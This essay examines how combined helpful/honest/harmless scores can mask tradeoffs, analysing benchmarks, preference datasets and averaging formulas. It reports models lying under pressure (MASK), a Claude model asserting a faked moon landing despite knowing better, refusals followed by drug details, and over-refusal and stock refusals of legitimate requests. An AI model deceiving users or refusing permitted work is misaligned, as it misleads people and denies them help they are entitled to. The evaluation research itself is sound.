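# Whether combined helpful, honest and harmless scores hide tradeoffs that separate measures would reveal

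## What helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness mean and how they are scored

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH) are properties that developers and researchers use to judge language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed them as a working definition of an "aligned" assistant, one that acts in line with human preferences and values.

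Published results often combine two or more of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a bundled score, a single number or verdict. A bundled score makes it easy to rank models, but it can stay level or even rise while one property improves and another gets worse. A separate score for each property would show the change. Researchers can measure how often this happens and whether it would matter to someone choosing a model.

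Askell and colleagues defined the three terms loosely. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not pretend to have knowledge or abilities it lacks. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) documents that later studies have defined all three differently.

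Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict, and Askell and colleagues wrote that "the best AI behavior will involve a compromise between them". Some conflicts arise even when only one person is involved, since an honest remark can hurt the person who asked for it. Others arise between people, as when help with a bomb serves the user but harms everyone near it. Askell and colleagues also thought that honesty might reduce to the other two, because people value not being deceived. They still listed it because they considered it distinct enough to deserve its own attention, which is a fair argument for scoring it separately.

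### Honesty and truthfulness

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches what the model itself represents as true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. It can only infer whether the sun is shining. If it gives its best guess and is wrong, the answer is honest but untruthful. If it instead gives whatever answer its questioners will mark as correct, it may often be right without being honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

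Any test of honesty also needs a way to find out what a model takes to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that without that insight, researchers have no working definition of honesty to apply.

The best-known test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). It has 817 questions that invite common errors. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because "No comment" passes, Lin and colleagues also scored informativeness. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human participant.

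MASK, a benchmark by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), tests honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Each item concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers ask about the fact neutrally several times and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, including a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that pushes a false story, a half-written draft containing falsehoods, and a request that invites made-up statistics. An LLM judge, a language model used for grading, extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the position taken under pressure with the belief. A statement that contradicts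 the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive answer does not. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. On a hand-labelled sample of 150 examples, the automated verdicts agreed with the human ones 86.4% of the time, which is decent, but small differences between models could still be noise.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A developer who reports factual accuracy as honesty may therefore be reporting mostly how big the model is. Askell and colleagues had a similar problem in 2021. Their honesty items mixed accuracy with humility and other things, and their models scored best in that category even though the same models made things up in open conversation.

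Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's test results for that model, describes a more recent case. When a system prompt steered it that way, the model sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning identified the claim as false, so more knowledge would not have fixed the answer. The model went along partly because it judged the request to be low-harm.

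### Harmlessness and refusal

Refusing is the simplest way to avoid harm, but it is not the only way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares how two OpenAI models responded to a request for the technical details of igniting a material common in fireworks. The first model, o3, which was trained to refuse dangerous requests, answered in full when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise but refused flatly when the phrasing was a little more suspicious. GPT-5, which was trained to keep its output safe rather than to sort requests into good and bad, responded to the first version by saying it would not give the details and pointing to safety standards and licensed professionals. That answer is harmless and of some use. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for excessive refusal, calls refusal "a false binary" for the same reason.

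A refusal can also contain harmful content. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes declined an explicit request about illegal drugs and then gave practical details close to what the user had asked for. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders counted many of these answers as failures.

Testers usually score harmlessness with two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) calls it the fulfillment rate and computes it over 440 unsafe requests. Over-refusal rate is the share of safe requests that a model declines. Testers measure it with prompts that only look dangerous, such as "how to kill a Python process" (*aiXamine*, 2025), which means stopping a computer program. Neither number means much alone, because a model can get an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything or an over-refusal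 rate of zero by refusing nothing.

Real models show a tradeoff between answering benign requests and responding harmlessly to harmful ones. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined 0% of benign requests, the best result of the five Claude models Anthropic compared, but gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, the worst of the five. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported the opposite tradeoff for Claude Sonnet 5 on coding-related cybersecurity tests. It refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused benign ones more often.

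### Helpfulness and preference training

The usual measure of helpfulness is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a rater prefers one model's answer to another's. The raters may be people or an LLM judge. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 such comparisons and converted them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. They typically asked raters to pick the "most helpful and honest" response, so the win rate combined helpfulness with honesty. Yuan and colleagues tried to separate helpfulness from safety by rating helpfulness from 1 to 4 and counting only the answers judged safe.

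Comparisons like these also train models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number $R$, so that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is $\sigma(R(A) - R(B))$. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in rewards into a probability, which is 50% when the rewards are equal and nearly 100% when A's is much higher. Developers then tune the language model to produce answers with a high $R$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the language model on the pairs directly. With either method, the model learns whatever tended to distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human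 Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), the standard practice is to use one reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness together, or two whose outputs developers combine by a rule of thumb.

### Four ways to bundle

A model could give either of two answers to the earlier fireworks request. Answer A supplies the technical details correctly and in full. Answer B falsely claims that the model has no information on the subject, then offers the safety standards and the advice to find a professional. The marks below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

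| | Helpful | Honest | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Averaging separate scores can give a dangerous answer and a dishonest one the same score. Anyone who publishes the average can reveal the difference by publishing the separate scores too. Even the score for a single property can be an average of this kind. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) scores honesty as the mean of two measures: how reliably a model admits ignorance when it would otherwise be wrong, and how rarely it declines questions it could have answered. A model that always says "I don't know" therefore gets 0.5, and so does a model that never says it and is sometimes wrong.

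Yuan and colleagues use a training reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety instead of averaging them, which would give answer A a score of 0 and answer B 0.6. The reward has no separate factor for honesty, but their helpfulness grader gives credit for transparent refusals and might mark B down for the false excuse.

In holistic scoring, a judge gives each answer one overall mark, such as 6 out of 10, or just picks the better answer. The judge implicitly decides how much helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each count. Another judge might give more weight to harmlessness or less to honesty, and there are no separate scores to check.

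A single rubric pass, in which one call to an LLM judge covers all the criteria and returns three marks, looks much safer but may be subject to the halo effect, where an overall impression influences the marks for distinct criteria. Answer B is polite and responsible in tone, so a judge that has just given it full marks for harmlessness might score its honesty at 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the honesty score would be wrong even though it was reported separately. The obvious remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call, but whether this works needs to be tested.

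One preference label per pair keeps the least information, because it records only "B over A". Preferring B is reasonable here, but training on that label would reward B's false claim of ignorance along with its decision to withhold the details. Dai and colleagues give a starker example with two answers to a question about how to become a serial killer. The more complete answer is better on helpfulness and the refusal is better on harmlessness, so a single label loses one of those judgments. Their raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness when they labelled the two separately, but 61.65% when they gave one combined label. The gap is not huge, but we would expect it if people settle the conflict in different ways.

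Some researchers instead write an explicit rule for combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one label. A baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) bases the label on harmlessness unless both answers are safe, in which case it uses helpfulness. This makes the priority visible but still produces only one label. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides both separate labels and a single combined label for the same pairs of answers. Models trained on the separate labels did significantly better than models trained on the combined one, but the training algorithm also differed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

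The fireworks marks are made up, so they show only that a combined score could mislead. Evidence that it does mislead would have to meet three conditions. First, in real models, a change in training or a new release must raise one property and lower another by more than the noise in the tests. Second, the drop must not show up in the combined score. If a collapse in honesty also lowers the average, a reader can see that something went wrong, even without knowing what. Third, someone who had the separate scores would have to act differently, by deploying another model or none. If everyone would make the same choice either way, they didn't need the information lost in the combined score.

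## How published evaluations combine the three scores

Askell and colleagues graphed accuracy on the first HHH test set both overall and, separately, by category. They wrote about fifty items each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, plus a similar number labelled "other", for about 200 in all. Each item has a query and two answers, and a model passes if it favours the better answer.

About a quarter of the items are "other", so the overall accuracy is not quite an HHH score. But the total has a smaller sampling error than the separate scores. For a model that gets 80% of items right, the error is about 11 points either way on fifty items and 5.5 points on all 200. When the separate tests are this small, pooling them may be the only way to tell two models apart.

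TruLens' *Honest, Harmless and Helpful Evaluations*, a guide to a toolkit for testing AI applications, sorts its checks into the three categories and gives developers a separate result for each, with no total. It repeats much of the 2021 wording, but its entry for honesty covers only accurate information and the ability to find it. The entry leaves out candour about the model's own limits, so the honesty result measures only truthfulness.

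### TrinityX and AlignX

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) publish an average of the helpful, honest and harmless scores in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* Their method, TrinityX, trains a separate add-on module for each property and mixes the modules' outputs as the model answers. They tried it on four small open models and scored the results on three tests.

| Property | Test | Score (0–100%) | Better |
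|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 805 general instructions | Win rate, with GPT-4o as judge | Higher |
| Honesty | 409 TruthfulQA items | Share truthful × share informative | Higher |
| Harmlessness | 3,021 items covering 14 kinds of harm | Share of answers that a classifier flags as unsafe | Lower |

With $W$ for the win rate, $T$ for the honesty score and $U$ for the unsafe share, the average is

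$$\text{Average} = \frac{W + T - U}{3}$$

Subtracting the unsafe share is correct, since a higher share is worse. If Kashyap and colleagues had instead added the safe share, $100 - U$, every average would be 33.3 points higher and the order of the models would be the same. But the resulting scale is odd, because a perfect model gets 66.7 and the worst possible model gets −33.3. H³Fusion, the earlier method that is their main comparison, starts at −3.13 before any HHH training. Kashyap and colleagues also call the unsafe share the "Safety Score", so a reader could easily mistake a high score for a good one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) avoids this confusion by flipping the sign of its harm measure, so that higher means safer, and reports it separately from helpfulness.

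Kashyap and colleagues describe their honesty score as the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, but their formula multiplies the share that are truthful by the share that are informative. If a model says "No comment" to half the questions and gives confident falsehoods to the rest, none of its answers is both truthful and informative, but the formula gives it a score of 25% (50% × 50%).

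Missing results also distort the average. For RAHF, a method aimed at helpfulness, the table has only an honesty score of 87.44%, and the average is 29.14, which is 87.44 divided by three. The average therefore counts the missing scores for win rate and unsafe answers as zeros, as if RAHF had lost every comparison and never given an unsafe answer.

The average and the unsafe share can rank two models very differently. After tuning on the honesty data alone, DeepSeek-7B had a slightly higher average than LLaMA-2-7B (48.91 against 48.69), but it gave unsafe answers 31.44% of the time, compared with 2.13% for LLaMA-2-7B. In the average, DeepSeek-7B's higher honesty score (87.88% against 63.01%) and slightly higher win rate roughly offset this fifteenfold difference.

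The full TrinityX method adds a fine-tuning stage to the mixture of modules. The table below gives a more informative comparison, showing results for the same model without that stage and with it.

| Base model | Unsafe answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 22.91% → 30.03% | 48.80 → 55.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.45% → 31.12% | 46.85 → 49.84 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.33% → 32.44% | 44.89 → 47.17 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 23.22% → 30.88% | 47.51 → 50.16 |

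All four models became less safe while their averages rose, as a critic of combined scores would predict. With 3,021 test items, the sampling error on each unsafe share is about 1.6 points either way, so the choice of questions does not explain an increase of 7 or 8 points. Kashyap and colleagues call the full version their strongest. Where they announce its result on LLaMA-2-7B, they report the win rate, the honesty score and the average, but not the unsafe share.

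The loss of safety after fine-tuning may depend on the test. Kashyap and colleagues also ran the models on HoneSet, a set of 930 queries about staying honest while being helpful, and the same fine-tuning stage lowered the unsafe share for all four models. For LLaMA-2-7B, it fell from 29.66% to 10.55%. HoneSet is not mainly a test of harmful requests, so I would give more weight to the first result, but fine-tuning did not make the models less safe on every test.

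The same researchers used the same formula a year later in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026). The paper introduces AlignX, which divides work among the modules differently. Adding fine-tuning again raised the unsafe share on all four base models, by roughly 4 to 5 points, while the averages rose by 6.5 to 8.1.

AlignX's best average, 54.13 on DeepSeek-7B, is below TrinityX's 55.12 on LLaMA-2-7B. In the results table, AlignX has the better win rate (97.10% against 96.75%) and fewer unsafe answers (27.95% against 30.03%), and does worse only on honesty (93.25% against 98.66%). However, the paper's text gives AlignX's win rate as 92.10%, which would put TrinityX ahead on helpfulness too. The TrinityX table has a smaller error, since LLaMA-2-7B's 48.69 should be 48.80 by the paper's own formula. Differences of a point or two between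 these methods probably mean little. The rise in unsafe answers is larger than that and appears in all eight before-and-after comparisons.

### One preference from several ratings

Both of those papers report the separate scores next to the average, so a reader can find the tradeoff by comparing them. The tradeoff is harder to find when the three are combined in the training data.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different AI models, along with numerical ratings and written critiques of the answers. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), GPT-4 rated each of the 255,864 answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. The four criteria do not include harmlessness.

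DPO requires pairs of answers rather than ratings, so the developers of Zephyr, an open chat model, converted the dataset into pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how they labelled the answer with the highest overall score "chosen" and a randomly picked one of the other three "rejected". This "binarized" version omits the four ratings and the gap between the two answers' scores.

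Other papers reduce the ratings to one score in other ways. *Alignment Data Map* averages the four criteria. *CleanRM* (October 2026) uses the overall score for UltraFeedback, only the helpfulness rating for another dataset with five ratings per answer, and the severity of the harm for a safety dataset. A "preferred" answer can therefore be the best overall, the most helpful or the least harmful, depending on the dataset.

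Researchers then often judge the resulting models by another average. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares methods for choosing answers for training pairs, using the mean of four benchmarks: mathematics, instruction-following, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rate. One method, DeltaQwen, raised the mean by 0.137 and another, MaxMin, by 0.111. MaxMin gained more on TruthfulQA, 0.150 against 0.130, though that gap is small enough to be noise. The case still shows how far a mean can be from measuring helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, since this one gives mathematics the same weight as truthfulness and leaves out harmlessness.

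*Helpful or Safe?* tests what the binarized labels contain by checking how often three other scorers also prefer the chosen answer in 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Random guessing would match the labels 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model that did not train on UltraFeedback | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model, with its usual combined score | 74.6% |
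| ArmoRM's safety output alone | 45.2% |

The last two rows come from the same network. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) explains that ArmoRM predicts 19 separate qualities and combines them into one score, with weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM's combined score agrees with the labels three times out of four, but its safety output alone agrees slightly less than half the time. *Helpful or Safe?* concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, not a universal measure of quality.

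A more mundane explanation is that few of the pairs raise a safety question. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) lists the main sources of UltraFeedback's prompts, such as TruthfulQA and ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. None of the sources it lists is a safety test. If both answers to a question about cooking pasta are safe, which one a safety scorer rates higher is close to random.

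Random guessing would give 50%, though, and the result was 24 pairs short of that. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033), which is weak evidence of a real tilt against safety. The size of the tilt is also unclear, because very different datasets could produce almost the same overall agreement rate. If the scorer guesses on every pair that doesn't raise a safety question, agreement would be 45% in a dataset where 10% of the pairs raise one and the label always favours the less safe answer in those pairs. It would be 45.2% in a dataset where 20% of the pairs raise one and the label favours the safer answer in about a quarter of them.

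Agreement below 50% might not reflect a safety conflict. If GPT-4 scores long, detailed answers higher and the safety scorer marks them down a little, agreement will fall below 50% even on harmless questions. Researchers could settle this by separating the pairs whose prompts raise a safety question from the rest and computing agreement for each group. If the tradeoff is real, agreement should be well below 50% on the safety-related prompts and close to 50% on the others.

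The re-scoring does show that UltraFeedback's labels follow general quality quite well but carry little or no preference for safety. A developer who trains on them as HHH labels would have little signal for harmlessness.

### Evaluators who keep the scores apart

In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues object to asking raters which of two answers is better, because one may have more ideas and the other may be more concise. Their raters instead scored four models from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, with a separate question for each criterion. The raters were two groups of crowdworkers and two language models.

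GPT-4 had the highest score most often and did best on helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3 scored highest on harmlessness and understandability, though often by a narrow margin. Someone choosing a model for a children's website might care about this difference, which a single vote would not have shown. But HELM Instruct has no criterion for honesty, so its separate scores do not give a full HHH profile. To name an overall winner, Zhang and colleagues still averaged the five criteria, and GPT-4 led in 16 of 28 combinations of rater and test set.

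In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against total scores. They tested 28 chatbots as emotional companions on ten capabilities, from recognising emotions to keeping safe boundaries. One of the ten, "calibrated challenge", includes not automatically agreeing with whatever the user says. They warn that a composite could give the same score to a warm, flattering reply and a restrained, precise one.

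One published evaluation reports three figures for each chatbot: its average capability, the penalties for harmful habits such as promising too much, and the score after penalties. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.780 before penalties and 0.548 after. No chatbot was best at everything. Almost all of them did well on safe boundaries, where the lowest score was 7.56 out of 10, but scores for staying with a user's uncertainty ranged from 3.08 to 8.6.

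Even so, CompanionBench has a leaderboard with one number per chatbot. Liu and colleagues estimate each chatbot's overall quality with a statistical model that corrects for how strict each LLM judge is. The estimate uses capability scores from before the penalties, so Haiku's drop from 0.780 to 0.548 does not affect its rank. The penalties are reported elsewhere, but a reader who looks only at the leaderboard will miss them.

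A third approach allows totals but makes them traceable. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database that links each score to the exact test behind it. It has five levels, from broadest to narrowest: the family of related benchmarks, any composite, the individual benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. A reader who sees a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" can find out which version of the test was used and who ran it. The cards flag missing information but give no grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness.

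### How typical these cases are

The examples above show that evaluators combine HHH scores, but not how often. TrinityX and AlignX share their authors and formula, so they are closer to one example than two. UltraFeedback is better evidence that the practice is common, since many developers train on its binarized version, but it leaves out harmlessness.

Reuel and colleagues come closest to an audit of reporting. Their database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, but includes only 10 named composites. That count doesn't show how common averaging is, because it excludes the informal averages that researchers put in the last column of a table, such as the TrinityX average. The audit also finds problems worse than averaging. For 96.5% of results, the record lacks at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation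 has reported a score. Reporting honesty separately is of limited use if these gaps prevent others from checking the score.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which many developers have used for preference training. They found gaps in what the data covers, faulty concepts of harm and poor-quality items. These problems matter because a separate harmlessness score is only as good as the idea of harm behind it. The audit covers one dataset and does not count how many evaluators publish combined scores. There seems to be no such count for HHH.

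### Why evaluators want one number

The most obvious reason to combine scores is to rank models. If one model is more helpful and another is safer, separate scores do not determine which should come first, but a leaderboard has to put one first. Liu and colleagues argue against composites but still ended up with a single ranking scale, which suggests that the pressure to rank is strong. An average settles the order by setting how much of one property makes up for a loss in another. In the TrinityX formula, one extra win in a hundred comparisons makes up for one extra unsafe answer in a hundred. Kashyap and colleagues say their formula reflects the tradeoffs accurately, but they do not defend treating those two changes as equal, and I doubt many people would choose to do so for a product.

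Readers also have limited time. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who build or use evaluations, and all the policy specialists among them said that policy readers need clear takeaways. So the default view of an Evaluation Card is a plain-language summary, with the technical detail one step away. This is a good reason to keep the summary short, but it can still report all three scores.

Cost matters more for human ratings than for automated ones. On one platform, Zhang and colleagues paid two crowdworkers a total of $0.76, plus platform charges, to rate a single response. At that price, rating all of UltraFeedback's answers would cost about $194,000. An LLM judge is much cheaper, but judging each of the four UltraFeedback criteria in a separate call would still take over a million calls instead of about 256,000. This is a reason to ask about all the criteria in one call, but it doesn't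 justify publishing only one number, because a judge can return several marks from a single call, though at the risk of a halo effect.

The best reason to combine the scores is that a training algorithm needs a rule for whether a change that makes answers more helpful but less safe counts as an improvement. Somebody has to set that rule, usually as a single reward. But the reward model need not learn only the final number. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, uses a reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third that combines them into a weighted score. When the researchers tried a reward model with only one output, the model trained on it learned to give the same stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests.

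## What an average can and cannot hide

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If $q_k$ is a model's score on property $k$, from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_k$ are positive and sum to 1, the average is

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k q_k$$

The ratio between two weights determines how much gain on one measure offsets a loss on the other. If helpfulness and honesty have equal weights, a gain of 0.10 on helpfulness offsets a loss of 0.10 on honesty. If honesty has twice the weight, offsetting that loss takes a helpfulness gain of 0.20.

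### Compensatory masking

Whatever positive weights an average uses, and whichever property someone considers critical, one system can have a higher average than another but a lower score on that property. Lonkar (2026) calls this compensatory masking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves it for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any weighted average.

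In the proof, system X scores 0 on the critical property $j$ and 1 on everything else, so its average is $1 - w_j$. System Y scores $b$ on every property, so its average is $b$. If $0 < b < 1 - w_j$, X has the higher average even though Y is better on the critical property. With three equal weights, an X that is never honest averages 0.667 and beats a Y that scores 0.65 on everything. Raising the weight on honesty to 0.9 cuts X's average to 0.1, which still beats a Y that scores 0.05 on everything.

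This proves only that such pairs can exist, and X is an absurd model. How much an average can hide in practice depends on how high it is. The other properties can contribute at most $1 - w_j$, so a model with average $S$ must satisfy

$$q_j \geq \frac{S - (1 - w_j)}{w_j}$$

If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, an average of 0.9 means that no score is below 0.7, and an average of 0.8 means that none is below 0.4. If the average is two-thirds or less, one of the scores could be 0.

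TrinityX's safety score is close to the lowest its average allows. On a scale where a perfect model gets 100, the full version's average on LLaMA-2-7B would be 88.5, which is possible only if at least 65.4% of its answers were safe. The actual figure was 70.0%. Its win rate and honesty score were both above 96%, so most of the shortfall in the average came from unsafe answers.

Economists have dealt for decades with averages that hide differences between their components. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) breaks down an index of countries' technological achievement in which Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. On patents, one of the index's eight indicators, Finland scores 19 and Japan 100, so the total would be a poor guide for someone looking for a country that produces inventions.

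### Changing the weights or the scale

These invented scores describe two more realistic models.

| | Helpful | Honest | Harmless | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.750 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.733 |

Model A comes first despite its poor honesty score. It leads model B by 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.05 on harmlessness, but trails by 0.25 on honesty. B therefore overtakes A whenever the weight on honesty exceeds the weight on helpfulness plus a fifth of the weight on harmlessness. Giving honesty a slightly higher weight, 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others, is enough to put B ahead by 0.735 to 0.725.

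Rescaling a metric can also reverse the ranking, even if the weights stay equal. Evaluators sometimes stretch a metric so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose the models' honesty scores run from 0.4 to 0.8. After stretching, A's honesty score is 0.25 and B's is 0.875, so their averages are 0.667 and 0.775. Stretching multiplied every gap in honesty by 2.5, which has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the honesty weight by 2.5. Honesty now has about 56% of the effective weight, although the published weights are still a third each.

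The result also depends on which other models are included. If the evaluators add one model with an honesty score of 0 and another with a score of 1, stretching no longer changes anything and A is ahead of B again, even though neither A nor B has changed.

For this reason, the OECD handbook recommends recalculating a composite with other scales, weights and formulas, and with some indicators left out, to see how far the ranking moves. Sometimes it hardly moves. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use software tools for financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the mean of nine metrics. LLM judges score six of the nine, so their scores carry two-thirds of the weight. Reducing that share from two-thirds to half produced a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.974 against the original, where 1 means an identical order. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so only one pair swapped places.

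A likely reason is that the nine metrics all measure parts of one skill, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may not be so closely related. But *FinTrace* shows that even when different weights could change a ranking in theory, they may barely change it in practice.

### When the weights do not matter

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on one. In that case, no positive weighting can put them in the wrong order. The difference between their averages is

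$$S(A) - S(B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left[ q_k(A) - q_k(B) \right]$$

If A dominates B, every bracket is zero or positive and at least one is positive. All the weights are positive, so the sum is above zero. A also gets a higher total than B under any other formula in which improving one score always raises the total.

If neither model dominates, each scores higher on at least one property and would rank first if that property got nearly all the weight. Arguing about weights is therefore worthwhile only when there is a tradeoff. Readers need the separate scores to tell whether there is one, because averages of 0.75 and 0.73 could come from one model dominating the other or from a tradeoff like the one between models A and B.

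Dominance becomes rarer as the number of properties grows. If each property were a coin toss between two models, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three properties but only 0.2% of the time with ten. Real scores tend to be correlated, which makes dominance more common than these figures suggest.

Even if one model dominates another, its higher average doesn't mean that it is good enough to use, since both might be dangerous. The proof also fails if a weight is zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that, for an educational model used by younger students, one might weight harmlessness at 0.8, helpfulness at 0.2 and honesty at 0. With those weights alone, a model could lie in every answer without losing a point. They probably don't intend this, since they also want minimum thresholds and elsewhere describe honesty about what AI can do as the foundation in education.

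### Rare conflicts in a large test

The score for a single property can also hide a tradeoff. Most prompts don't set helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness against each other. If only a few prompts in a test do, good results on the rest can outweigh bad results on those few in the average.

Consider an invented honesty test with 1,000 prompts, of which 20 put pressure on the model to lie.

| | Honest on 980 ordinary prompts | Honest on 20 conflict prompts | Total |
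|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 960 (98%) | 4 (20%) | 964 (96.4%) |
| Model D | 940 (96%) | 18 (90%) | 958 (95.8%) |

Model C has the higher honesty score but lies on most of the conflict prompts, which are the ones that test its honesty. If conflict prompts are a share $c$ of the test, a drop of $d$ on them lowers the total by only $c \times d$. Here $c$ is 2%, so even going from always honest to never honest on these prompts would lower the total by only two points. The sampling error on the total is about 1.2 points either way, so a smaller drop could easily be mistaken for noise.

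Reporting helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately would not fix this, because the 96.4% is already a separate honesty score. The evaluator also has to report conflict prompts separately, or build a test that consists mostly of them, like MASK.

In a small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026), an LLM judge labelled 54 model outputs for things such as task success, policy compliance and safety risk. The judge agreed with Reynolds's own labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label. But most outputs had the same label, so a judge could get a high agreement rate by always giving the most common answer. The judge's label never matched Reynolds's on the outputs that Reynolds had marked as a safety risk. The pilot shows that a judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss every risky output, but it is weak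 evidence about LLM judges in general because it had only 18 different test items and one person's provisional labels.

The mix of prompts has a similar effect on tests of refusal. Suppose a permissive model answers every safe request but refuses only half of the unsafe ones, while a cautious model answers 85% of the safe requests and refuses 95% of the unsafe ones. An evaluator who reports the share of requests that each model handled correctly would get these results:

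| Unsafe share of the test | Permissive model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 86% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |

The evaluator chooses the winner, perhaps without noticing, when choosing how many unsafe requests to include. Reynolds avoided this problem by designing a benchmark to detect both over-refusal and under-refusal without putting them on one scale.

### Other ways to combine the scores

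An evaluator who wants a ranking but dislikes the average has several alternatives. Applied to models A and B, they give different winners.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.750 | 0.733 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.724 | 0.733 | B |
| Worst property | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| Honesty of at least 0.6, then the average | Fails | 0.733 | B |
| Harmlessness first, strictly | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
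| Harmlessness first with 0.10 of slack, then honesty | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |

**The geometric mean** multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root:

$$G = \left( \prod_{k=1}^{n} q_k \right)^{1/n}$$

A low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average, and a score of zero makes the result zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, calculates both means and treats a large gap between them as a warning that strong metrics are making up for a weak one. The gap is 0.026 for model A and less than 0.001 for model B.

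*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) points out another advantage of the geometric mean in a discussion of how to average computer performance. Dividing every model's score on a metric by the same baseline doesn't change the ranking. Subtracting something from the scores first, as in the stretching example, can still change it.

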